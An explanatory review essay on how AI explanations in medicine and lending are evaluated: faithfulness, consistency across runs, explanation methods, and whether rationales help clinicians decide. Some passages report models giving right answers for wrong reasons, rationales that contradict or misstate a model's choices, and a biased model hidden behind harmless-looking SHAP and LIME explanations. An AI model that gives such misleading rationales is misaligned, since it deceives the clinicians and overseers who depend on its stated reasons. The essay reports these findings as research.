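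Five experts rated Mistral Large's explanations for its answers to 27 of the questions. In 85% of the paired ratings, both experts rated the explanation favourably. But the model answered only about 65% of all the questions correctly, so if these 27 were typical, the experts must have approved of some explanations for wrong answers.

The researchers then reversed the comparisons in the questions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "none of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original questions, still chose the old answer 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "none of the above" for more than 24% of the reversed questions. If a model recommends the same check for a high temperature and a low one, the direction of the reading made no difference to its recommendation, even if its explanation cites the high temperature.

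These two results don't prove that the explanations the experts liked had no real reasoning behind them. The experts rated Mistral Large, not Claude, and they saw no explanations for reversed questions. Their agreement beyond chance was also low (kappa 0.22 to 0.28). De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed questions by hand, but some of the old answers may still have been sensible, since a stuck valve can make a room too cold as well as too hot. A stronger test would have the same experts rate one model's explanations for both versions of each question. If they approved equally of both, their approval couldn't be used to detect this fault.

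### Rating only the successes

A study's design can exclude cases where experts might approve of the reasons given for a wrong recommendation. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, asked language models whether 390 patients on an antidepressant would recover within twelve weeks. The best method, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified 72% of the patients who recovered and 62% of those who didn't, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 67%. The model also wrote a five-sentence rationale for each prediction.

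A psychiatrist and two trainees rated the rationales from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.3 for medical correctness and 4.2 for helpfulness. However, they rated only the rationales for the 256 cases that the model had predicted correctly, not those for the other 134. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the scores.

More importantly, the missing ratings would have shown whether psychiatrists could use the rationales to spot wrong predictions. When the model predicted recovery, it was right only 52% of the time. If the rationales for its wrong predictions had also scored about 4.3, a convincing rationale would not have helped a psychiatrist judge whether the prediction was right. If they had scored 2, a weak rationale could have been a warning that the prediction was wrong. The study doesn't show which is the case, although the researchers already had the 134 rationales.

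### What happens when training rewards only the answer?

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which judges the quality of responses. Some reward models compare two responses, list reasons for preferring one and then choose. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such models prefer a response for the same reasons people do.

They began with written human comments on pairs of responses. GPT-5 split each comment into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven of them. The model under test then had to list its own top five reasons. Another language model paired the two lists and scored each pair from 0 to 1. Each reason could be used only once, so one vague statement couldn't count as a match for several human reasons. The score for a case is:

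$$\text{match} = \frac{\text{total score of the best pairing}}{\text{number of human reasons}}$$

In one case, the responses were sets of adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human annotator gave four reasons for their choice, including that one response exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the same response as the annotator. o3 found three of the four reasons and scored 0.75. o3-mini scored 0 because it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

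The researchers then trained two copies of a model. One earned a reward whenever its choice matched the human choice. The other earned that reward multiplied by a score for how well its reasons matched human reasons, so it needed both to earn a high reward. During training, the two copies were almost equally good at choosing. But the first copy's match with human reasons fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21 on the main set, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate set of creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The second copy's match rose to 0.37 on the main set but only to 0.25 on creative writing, so most of the gain didn't carry over.

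Wang and colleagues call a right choice with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its goals during training. Hidden goals aren't needed to explain this result. Training that rewards only the choice does little to teach a model to check an advert's length when an easier clue works nearly as well.

Rewarding the reasons also improved the answers. On two outside benchmarks, the larger model averaged 84.6% with the combined reward and 80.3% with the reward for choices alone. This is good evidence that a model can learn something from human reasons that human verdicts leave out. But the task was to judge which response people prefer, so human opinion also defined the right answer. The results therefore don't show that copying doctors' reasons would help a model predict a patient's survival, which doesn't depend on what doctors believe about it.

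### The case for matching experts: asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for comparing a model's reasons with expert knowledge comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program learned a readable rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, but doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

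The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the pattern to send them home would have deprived them of that treatment.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the researchers chose a simpler model. Measuring accuracy on past patients would not have exposed the danger, because the asthma pattern made predictions for those patients more accurate.

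Caruana and colleagues later found the same pattern in an additive model of 14,199 patients. They suggested deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers and a physician edited the model so that asthma gave patients an average risk.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that such edits miss the underlying problem. The model correctly estimated patients' chances of surviving with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know the patients' chances of surviving at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. Assigning asthma patients an average risk is safer than assigning them a low one, but it still doesn't estimate their risk at home. The doctors' objection therefore showed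 that something was wrong, but it couldn't supply the correct estimate.

### The case against: systems that outperform physicians

If a system is better than the experts, forcing it to reason as they do could make it worse. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A hospital that accepted only the diagnoses those physicians found convincing might have rejected many correct ones.

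EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation used to test MAI-DxO did not establish whether patients would do better. Hospitals would normally refer such hard cases to specialists rather than generalists. The cases also came with an expected diagnosis, so someone had already worked it out. MAI-DxO therefore beat generalists at reaching conclusions that medical experts could already justify. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the system reasons in ways unknown to medicine.

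Whether experts agree with a system depends partly on which experts are asked. In De Silva and colleagues' study, nine practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of 40 questions, and leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that none of the practitioners got right. The correct answers came from rules written by other engineers. A panel of these practitioners might have rejected good advice that the engineers who wrote those rules would have recognised.

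Experts have accepted some false reasons, such as the now discredited idea that bacteria eat the glucose in spinal fluid. A system trained to give the reasons experts accepted would have repeated the mistake.

The more serious objection is that a system can learn to state expert reasons without using them. If the ward's developers trained the language model to match doctors' rationales, it would write better sentences about the wound, but the lactate order would still trigger the alert. In a related failure, when Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching human reasons, it began to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning.

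Expert alignment is therefore more useful for detecting possible problems than as a goal. A mismatch is a good reason to investigate, as it was in the asthma case. A close match is reassuring only if tests also show that the stated reasons affect the recommendation.

### How to tell a discovery from an error

Suppose a model predicts that pneumonia patients who take a common blood pressure drug are less likely to die, and doctors can't explain why. The drug might protect the lungs, or doctors might prescribe it mostly to healthier people. If counterfactual tests confirm that the model relies on whether patients take the drug, the next step is to find out which explanation is right.

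Experts should have a chance to look things up before their answers are compared with a system's. In Jin and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose from 77.8% to 95.2% when they could use outside resources, so some disagreements may only reflect what a doctor remembers. In one case that both the physician and the student got wrong, GPT-4V correctly identified a tongue ulcer as a rare complication of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. The complication was already known, so an expert could confirm the reasoning afterwards.

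If the literature has no answer, researchers can test the pattern at hospitals with different habits. Lasko and colleagues point out that a powerful model can learn from which doctor ordered a test or whether the laboratory ran it at the weekend. They don't consider this cheating, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why, but such clues can change from one hospital to the next. If the drug predicts survival even where doctors give it to sicker patients, it becomes less likely that the pattern arose because healthier patients received the drug. Finding the same pattern elsewhere isn't enough on its own, because the asthma pattern would appear at every hospital that sends patients with asthma to intensive care.

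Researchers therefore also need to compare patients who received the same care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) states that the pneumonia project needed to estimate the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. Hospital records can help with this only if they include the treatment and the doctors' reasons for choosing it. A silent trial, in which the system makes predictions that doctors never see, would not solve the problem, because doctors would keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care, most would survive, and the dangerous prediction would look correct.

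A randomised trial gives the clearest answer because it assigns care by chance rather than by a doctor's judgement. Researchers could test the blood pressure drug this way, but it would be unethical to send home randomly chosen pneumonia patients with asthma. When a trial is impossible, the evidence a hospital needs should depend on what the recommendation would change. An unexplained suggestion to add a cheap, safe test may be worth trying, but one to withhold intensive care should not override the doctors' objection.

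## How consistent are the reasons, and does a better explanation cost consistency?

Suppose the doctor on the surgical ward reopens the sepsis alert, and the rationale now cites the patient's lungs instead of her wound. The doctor has good reason to distrust both versions if nothing in the record has changed, but the new rationale may be exactly what the doctor needs if a chest X-ray has just come back showing pneumonia.

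Researchers can check consistency across repeated runs of the same case, across similar cases, across explanation methods, and between a rationale and its recommendation. A system can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

### Measuring agreement across runs

The simplest measure counts matching pairs. Four runs form six pairs. If three runs recommend surgery and one recommends chemotherapy, three of the six pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.5. If the runs split two and two, only two pairs match, and agreement is 0.33. In general, if $n_j$ of the $n$ runs give answer $j$:

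$$P = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Some studies instead report the share of runs that gave the most common answer. A 3–1 split scores 0.75 on this measure, so its scores aren't comparable with the other measure's.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does for two experts, but it works for any number of runs:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}, \qquad \bar{P}_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

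Here $\bar{P}$ is the average pairwise agreement over all cases, and $p_j$ is the share of all answers that recommend treatment $j$. Suppose 80% of a model's answers recommend chemotherapy and 20% recommend surgery. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If the actual agreement is 0.84, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

### How often do recommendations change?

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) covers 107 cases of liver, bile duct or pancreatic cancer from one Korean hospital, where a team of specialists had decided on the treatment. Four language models each read the same case summaries four times, in fresh sessions, and chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, monitoring and further tests.

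| Model | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Match with the team, first answer | Match with the team, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1% | 0.737 | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 0.572 | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.5% | 0.535 | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 0.430 | 72.9% | 69.3% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 had almost the same pairwise agreement, but Claude had the higher kappa because it spread its answers more evenly over the treatments. GPT-4o was the least consistent model, but its first answers matched the team's most often. When each model's most common answer for each case was used, Gemini matched the team most often. That comparison leaves out the 5 to 10 cases per model with no single most common answer, so it probably overstates the models' agreement with the team slightly.

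High agreement doesn't make a recommendation good. The team chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have been perfectly consistent and would have matched the team in 72% of cases, about as often as the best models. But it would have recommended chemotherapy for all 25 patients for whom the team chose surgery.

Agreement can be much lower on decisions that divide doctors. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases, each with a yes-or-no decision, and put each case to six models five times. All five runs agreed in half of the 24 combinations of model and case. In six combinations the runs split three to two, the most even split possible.

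One of these cases involved a 72-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat whose bleeding ulcer doctors had just treated. Three models usually recommended restarting her blood thinner before she went home and emphasized that the bleeding had stopped, while the other three usually recommended against it because the ulcer needed time to heal. Two rationales can also list many of the same facts but support opposite recommendations. In a case about a blood transfusion, GPT-4o and Grok 3 both cited the patient's heart disease, his lack of symptoms and the danger of giving him too much fluid, but GPT-4o usually advised waiting and Grok usually advised the transfusion.

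The study also shows that a model can be consistently wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended against discharging a man with pneumonia in all five runs, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. OpenEvidence did not change its recommendation in any of the four cases, yet Landon and colleagues report that it was the only model not to mention the stroke risk of the woman with the ulcer. The models date from early 2025, and five runs are too few to rank them reliably.

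### A steady model among divided experts

Sarcomas are rare cancers of tissues such as fat and muscle. In *The imitation game*, Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025) used five sarcoma cases that 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria had already assessed. They gave each case to four models 21 times, once for every centre.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same treatment plan in all 21 runs of every case. For a tumour in the groin, it always recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery, a plan that no centre had chosen. But the centres hardly agreed on that case, and only three chose the most common plan. Claude's plan matched the centres' most common choice in three of the five cases.

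Claude's perfect consistency is probably due largely to its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each word. The researchers set it to zero so that Claude would always choose the most likely word. They couldn't do this for OpenAI's o1, whose most common plan accounted for only 47.6% of its runs in the median case. DeepSeek-R1 had the same median even with the temperature set to zero, but the app the researchers used to access it may not have applied the setting.

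Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's output more repeatable but not more reliable. It can also hide useful variation. If a model's answers vary most on the cases where experts disagree, that variation could warn a doctor that the question is open. In the sarcoma study, all four models recommended surgery alone in every run for one slow-growing abdominal tumour, and 11 of the 21 centres also chose it. For the groin tumour, the models disagreed with each other, and two of them varied from run to run. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that developers should measure the variation before suppressing it.

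Explanations often depend on counterfactual claims, for example that a patient would have avoided liver damage without a certain drug. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, asked seven models the same yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs five times each. Each model's consistency across repeats was moderate to high, but lower for counterfactual questions than for questions about whether two things tend to occur together. The models agreed with each other less than with themselves. Two language models wrote the questions, and HIV experts found the counterfactual ones weak in realism and depth, so some of the inconsistency may come from poor questions.

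### Do similar cases get similar reasoning?

All these studies compare recommendations, but Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tried to compare the reasoning behind them. Experienced doctors seem to reuse mental templates, so a cardiologist approaches most cases of chest pain in roughly the same way. Patel tested whether language models do something similar.

Five models each worked through 50 difficult published cases under three sets of instructions, producing 750 written explanations. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph. Its points were findings, diagnoses and other elements of the argument, and its lines showed how they were related, for example that a finding supported one diagnosis or counted against another. Patel grouped the cases by organ system and similarity of content and scored how alike the graphs were, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.475 for similar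 cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones.

That is weak evidence that the models reason afresh each time, because the score would have been about the same almost regardless of how they reasoned. In Patel's own analysis, about 89% of the score came from the general shape of the graphs, which was nearly the same for all cases. Most of the rest came from pairs of graphs that both lacked a certain element, which counted as a match. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3%. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, almost as high as the real ones.

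When Patel counted only the clinical content, similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones (0.0021 against 0.0006), but both numbers are close to zero. Even two graphs that GPT-5.4 made from the same explanation scored only 0.43 on content. The measure depended heavily on wording, and allowing for synonyms helped only slightly. The groups were also so broad that two patients in the same group could have different lung diseases, which should not get the same reasoning. No doctors worked through the cases to show how much overlap to expect. Patel therefore presents the result as a failure to detect reusable templates, not as proof that the models have none.

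Pairs of models that both reached the right diagnosis had graphs about as similar as pairs that both got it wrong (0.488 and 0.484). Here too, the score barely reflects clinical content, so we can learn little from this result about whether correct models reason alike. Instructions to reflect on each diagnosis produced about a third more analysis of what distinguishes one disease from another, but no more similarity between cases. Reasoning that deals with the details of one patient may well look less like the reasoning for the next.

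### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can give different reasons for the same prediction by the same model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) recounts a 2022 study in which SHAP, LIME and gradient-based methods produced substantially different feature attributions, and practitioners had no reliable way to choose among them. The paper adds that two types of model can make the same predictions but lead to different advice for a refused loan applicant about what to change.

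Some of the disagreement is noise. SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples of altered cases, so two runs of the same method can differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this noise by changing only the random seed, the number that determines which samples are drawn, and used the result as a baseline for judging whether other changes had a larger effect. A bank that compares SHAP with LIME should also measure the noise first, because a gap between the methods means little if it is no larger than the gap between two runs of LIME. Larger samples reduce the noise and bring each method closer to its exact answer, so in this case consistency and accuracy improve together.

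Other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a chosen baseline among the features, while LIME fits a simple model around one case, so different numbers don't by themselves make either method wrong. Agreement doesn't prove much either. An earlier study cited in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* showed that a developer could hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations from both SHAP and LIME, because both methods test the model on unrealistic cases that it can learn to recognise.

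*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to groups of models that predicted about equally well. With SHAP, the most important input differed in 10–12% of comparisons. With LIME it almost never did, and on wine-quality data all 27 models appeared to rely mainly on the same input. LIME therefore got a perfect score on a check that applied only where models disagreed. It is unclear whether the models really shared a main input or LIME's simple fit missed differences that SHAP found.

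A method can also do well by one standard and less well by another. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared methods that highlight the parts of a tissue image that led a neural network to detect cancer. It measured each method's overlap with pathologists' marks by dividing the area both had marked by the area either had marked. GradCAM++, which uses the network's later layers to produce fairly smooth maps, scored highest at 0.52, and SHAP scored 0.46. But SHAP did best on a deletion test of faithfulness. When software gradually removed the pixels SHAP ranked highest, the predicted probability of cancer fell by an average of 0.61. The overlap scores cover only images that the network classified correctly, so they don't show which method would best expose an error.

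### How much should an explanation change?

SHAP's maps also seemed to vary more than the others between images with similar structure, although da Silva judged this by eye. If so, the most faithful method in that study was also the least consistent. A fixed sentence under every alert would be perfectly consistent but give no information about the patient. We should expect some conflict between faithfulness and consistency, because a faithful explanation has to change when a relevant fact changes. If a nurse cancels the lactate order and the alert disappears, an explanation that stays the same must have been wrong at least once.

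Researchers measure this kind of stability by making small changes to a case and recording the largest change in its explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as:

$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = \max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the original case, $y$ is any case within a small distance $r$ of it, and $\Phi$ is the list of numbers that the explanation assigns to the inputs. Suppose an explanation assigns 30 points to a patient's temperature and 20 to her pulse. When her temperature is slightly lower, the points change to 27 and 24. The distance between the two explanations is √(3² + 4²), or 5. If no other case within $r$ produces a larger distance, the sensitivity is 5.

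The lowest possible sensitivity is 0, and any constant explanation achieves it. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair the measure with one they call infidelity, which compares the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\right]$$

In this formula, $f$ is the model and $I$ is a change to the inputs, usually a fairly large one. The result is an average over many such changes. An explanation that assigns zero to every input never varies, but it predicts that no change to the patient will affect her risk.

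Smoothing can make an explanation steadier by averaging it over many slightly altered copies of the case. It can also make the explanation more faithful. Suppose a model's risk estimate rises by about 10 points per degree of temperature, but the curve has tiny ripples and is falling at exactly 38.6 °C. An explanation based on the slope at that point would suggest that a higher temperature lowers the risk. The average slope over nearby temperatures is close to 10, which is a much better guide to the effect of a whole degree. Yeh and colleagues proved that moderate smoothing can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity, and in their experiments it reduced both in most cases.

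Smoothing does harm when the model's output changes abruptly. If the alert depends on whether the temperature is above 38.5 °C, an average over a wide range will hide the cutoff. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites work in which averaging drastically reduced faithfulness, and other work in which it was guaranteed to increase faithfulness under certain assumptions. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness for image networks. These networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, so an exact explanation looks like noise. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce a smoother map by explaining a simplified stand-in for the network, and the researchers measure how far the stand-in departs from the original.

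Developers can also smooth the model instead of its explanation. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) does this by hiding random parts of the input and averaging the model's outputs, which can guarantee that small changes to the set of highlighted inputs won't alter the prediction. A stronger guarantee requires hiding more of the input, which tends to make the predictions less accurate. The explanation can still describe the smoothed model accurately, but that model differs from the original and may be worse.

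*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance depends on the task. That seems right, as long as developers know what they are giving up. An engineer looking for a fault needs to see every jump in the model, even if the explanation is hard to read. A loan applicant might reasonably prefer a steadier account of what generally counts, but not if it hides the cutoff that led to the refusal.

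### Averaging over models and runs

Retraining creates a conflict that adjusting a single model's explanation can't remove. In lending data, income and the debt-to-income ratio are usually strongly correlated, so two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking has to use the same order for both, and a complete ranking can't leave the two inputs tied.

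The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. A bank could therefore give an applicant a different main reason for a refusal just because it retrained its model with a new random seed.

Their solution is to train many models and average the importance that each one gives to an input. If two inputs differ by $\Delta$ on average, and that difference varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the minimum number of models is:

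$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The bank needs 11 models if the variation is twice the difference, and 271 if it is ten times the difference. When two inputs matter equally, no number of models will determine their order, so the bank should report a tie.

The average explanation is stable, but it doesn't necessarily explain the decision. If the bank used one model to refuse the loan, an average over 25 models mostly describes models that weren't used to assess the applicant. The bank can avoid this by basing its decision on the average prediction of all 25. Because Shapley values add up across models, the average of the 25 explanations for a single applicant is exactly the explanation of the averaged model. The bank then gets a faithful and fairly stable explanation, but it has to run 25 models and sometimes report a tie.

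Language models' outputs are harder to average. A hospital could run a model four times and use the most common recommendation, as Jo and colleagues did in their second comparison. This brought Claude and Gemini closer to the specialists' decisions but didn't help GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The most common recommendation may also have no single rationale. Three runs might recommend chemotherapy, one because the tumour surrounds an artery, one because the patient is frail and one because the cancer may have spread. Showing only the best-written rationale would hide this disagreement, so the hospital should at least show how the runs split and which reasons recurred.

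### Training rationales to fit their recommendations

A rationale that contradicts its own recommendation is a defect. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained by an earlier method wrote that a baby with repeated gasping needed immediate evaluation, then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours.

One cause is that developers often train a model to explain the correct answers in its training data, but in use it has to explain its own answers, which may be wrong. Reason2Decide addresses this by training the model in two stages. The model first learns only to write rationales. It then learns to predict and explain together, and gradually switches from explaining the correct answer to explaining its own prediction, up to 90% of the time.

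The researchers tested the method on nurses' notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, where the model chose among 12 recommendations, from home care to the emergency department. With a 250-million-parameter model, the method scored 59.9 on macro F1, which gives each recommendation equal weight, compared with 57.1 for ordinary training on recommendations alone. An LLM judge rated how well the rationales justified the recommendations at 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.05 to 4.09 for two versions of the earlier method. No human rated the rationales, and another language model had written most of those used for training.

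Reason2Decide also had a flaw. When the model's prediction was wrong, the training example still contained a rationale for the correct answer. If the model had predicted home care for an emergency, it learned to follow "home care" with reasons to go to hospital. Hasan, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Reason2Decide-C*, describe a successor, R2D-C, that mostly uses the model's own prediction when the model is confident in it. R2D-C also feeds each rationale back into the model, which has to recover the recommendation from the rationale alone. Training minimises a combined penalty:

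$$L = \alpha L_{\text{prediction}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{rationale}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{recovery}}$$

The three terms penalise wrong predictions, rationales that differ from the training examples, and failures to recover the recommendation. $\alpha$ is 0.7 for most of training.

On the nurses' notes, Reason2Decide reached the same recommendation from its rationale as from the note in 45% of cases, compared with 86% for R2D-C. Macro F1 was nearly the same, at 59.9 for Reason2Decide and 60.3 for R2D-C, so the gain in consistency did not reduce accuracy.

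The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the older model was bad at inferring recommendations from rationales. It recovered the correct recommendation only 47% of the time even from the *reference* rationales, and R2D-C raised this to 83%. On a task with 49 possible diagnoses, the older model almost never recovered the correct one from the reference rationales, although it was over 99% accurate when it saw the patients' symptoms. Its consistency scores were low partly because nobody had trained it to work backwards from a rationale, so they don't show that its rationales contradicted its recommendations.

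A rationale can also score high just by restating the recommendation. "This patient should go to the emergency department now" reveals the recommendation perfectly but gives no evidence for it. An LLM judge did rate R2D-C's rationales 4.87 out of 5 on how well they justified the recommendation, but the researchers say their measures don't establish faithfulness. The model still writes each rationale after it has chosen the recommendation.

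### When a better match makes the reasons less influential

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested consistency and influence separately. They asked four small models to decide whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home", and to explain why. Before training, the models often judged an image persuasive just because it showed a coffee machine. The researchers trained them on larger models' rationales, some of which also weighed evidence against the image.

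They then scored the rationales in three ways. One LLM judge checked whether the image supported the rationale's claims, and another checked whether the rationale led to the decision. To test whether the cited evidence influenced the answer, the researchers used software to weaken that evidence, for example by editing an object in the image, and recorded whether the model became less confident in its original answer.

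Training raised the average share of rationales that the image supported from 61.5% to 79.3%, and the share that fitted the decision by about 9 percentage points. Accuracy also improved. But the untrained models scored highest on the influence test. Rewarding models only for correct answers also lowered their influence score, so training on rationales may not be the only cause. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' rationales mentioned many visual details, and that the smaller models learned to cite details that mattered less to their decisions.

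The loss was small for most models and notable for only one. The influence test is fairly crude, since it counts any fall in confidence as a success. Human reviewers also judged that about a quarter of the edits did not have the intended effect. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that a rationale can fit a recommendation better while describing the recommendation's causes less well.

### Where the conflict is real

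Developers can remove sampling noise, or contradictions between a rationale and its recommendation, without making explanations worse. Explanations can get worse when developers require them to be the same for models that rely on different inputs, or for two similar patients on either side of a cutoff. Comparing explanation methods is useful for finding problems, but agreement between them isn't worth pursuing for its own sake, because they can agree by missing the same thing.

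There is little evidence on how consistent the reasons are when language models advise doctors. The repeated-run studies mainly count changes in the recommendation, and none measures both how much the reasons vary and whether they are faithful. A better experiment would run each case many times in three versions: unchanged, with an irrelevant detail altered, and with a decisive fact altered. The reasons should vary little among runs of the unchanged case, and no more when the irrelevant detail changes. A model that invents a new explanation each time would fail on the unchanged case. The reasons should also change clearly when the decisive fact does, which would not happen if the model used a fixed template.

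## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even a faithful and consistent explanation may not help its reader make better decisions. Researchers test this by having people decide cases with and without explanations, including some cases where the system's advice is wrong, and comparing their decisions with the right answers.

### How an average can hide harm

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts four possible responses to advice. Appropriate reliance consists of two of them, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The others are following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. If there are only two options to choose from, the first two responses always lead to a correct decision and the others never do. The share of correct decisions is then:

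$$\text{accuracy} = a\,f_r + (1 - a)(1 - f_w)$$

Here $a$ is the share of advice that is right, $f_r$ is how often people follow right advice, and $f_w$ is how often they follow wrong advice.

Suppose a bank's system gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, loan officers follow 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so they decide 68 + 10 = 78 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so they decide 76 + 4 = 80 correctly. Their overall accuracy improves, but they catch only 4 of the system's 20 errors instead of 10. If the system later gets only 60 applications right and officers follow its advice at the same rates, those with explanations will decide 65 correctly and those without will decide 71.

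Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, and to include enough wrong advice to measure its effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the system was wrong on four of the eight questions each participant saw. An error rate that high makes harm easy to detect, but it may also make people warier than they would be of a system that rarely fails.

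Participants in a skin-cancer task described in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) were right 53% of the time on their own. After they saw the system's prediction, their accuracy rose on every case the system got right and fell on every case it got wrong.

### Radiologists and three formats of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group had no help from a model. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

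| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no support | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. For the list, following the advice means giving its first diagnosis.

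The list did worse partly because its first item was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, while the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in four. The radiologists were also much more likely to follow a wrong list than a wrong step-by-step diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye and tumours throughout her body. The step-by-step reasoning used the long blindness as a clue and led to the correct diagnosis, a melanoma that had started in the eye. The list started with metastatic carcinoma and didn't include melanoma.

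That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases the right diagnosis was second on the list. The ranking itself may have been persuasive. In the eye case, the list described its first diagnosis as the "best fit" and gave reasons against the other four, so it read more like a conclusion than a set of open possibilities.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being able to check it and spot errors. Their results support this explanation only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, with almost no reasoning to check, rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw every step. The step-by-step group probably did better than the single-diagnosis group because it got better advice and followed correct advice more readily.

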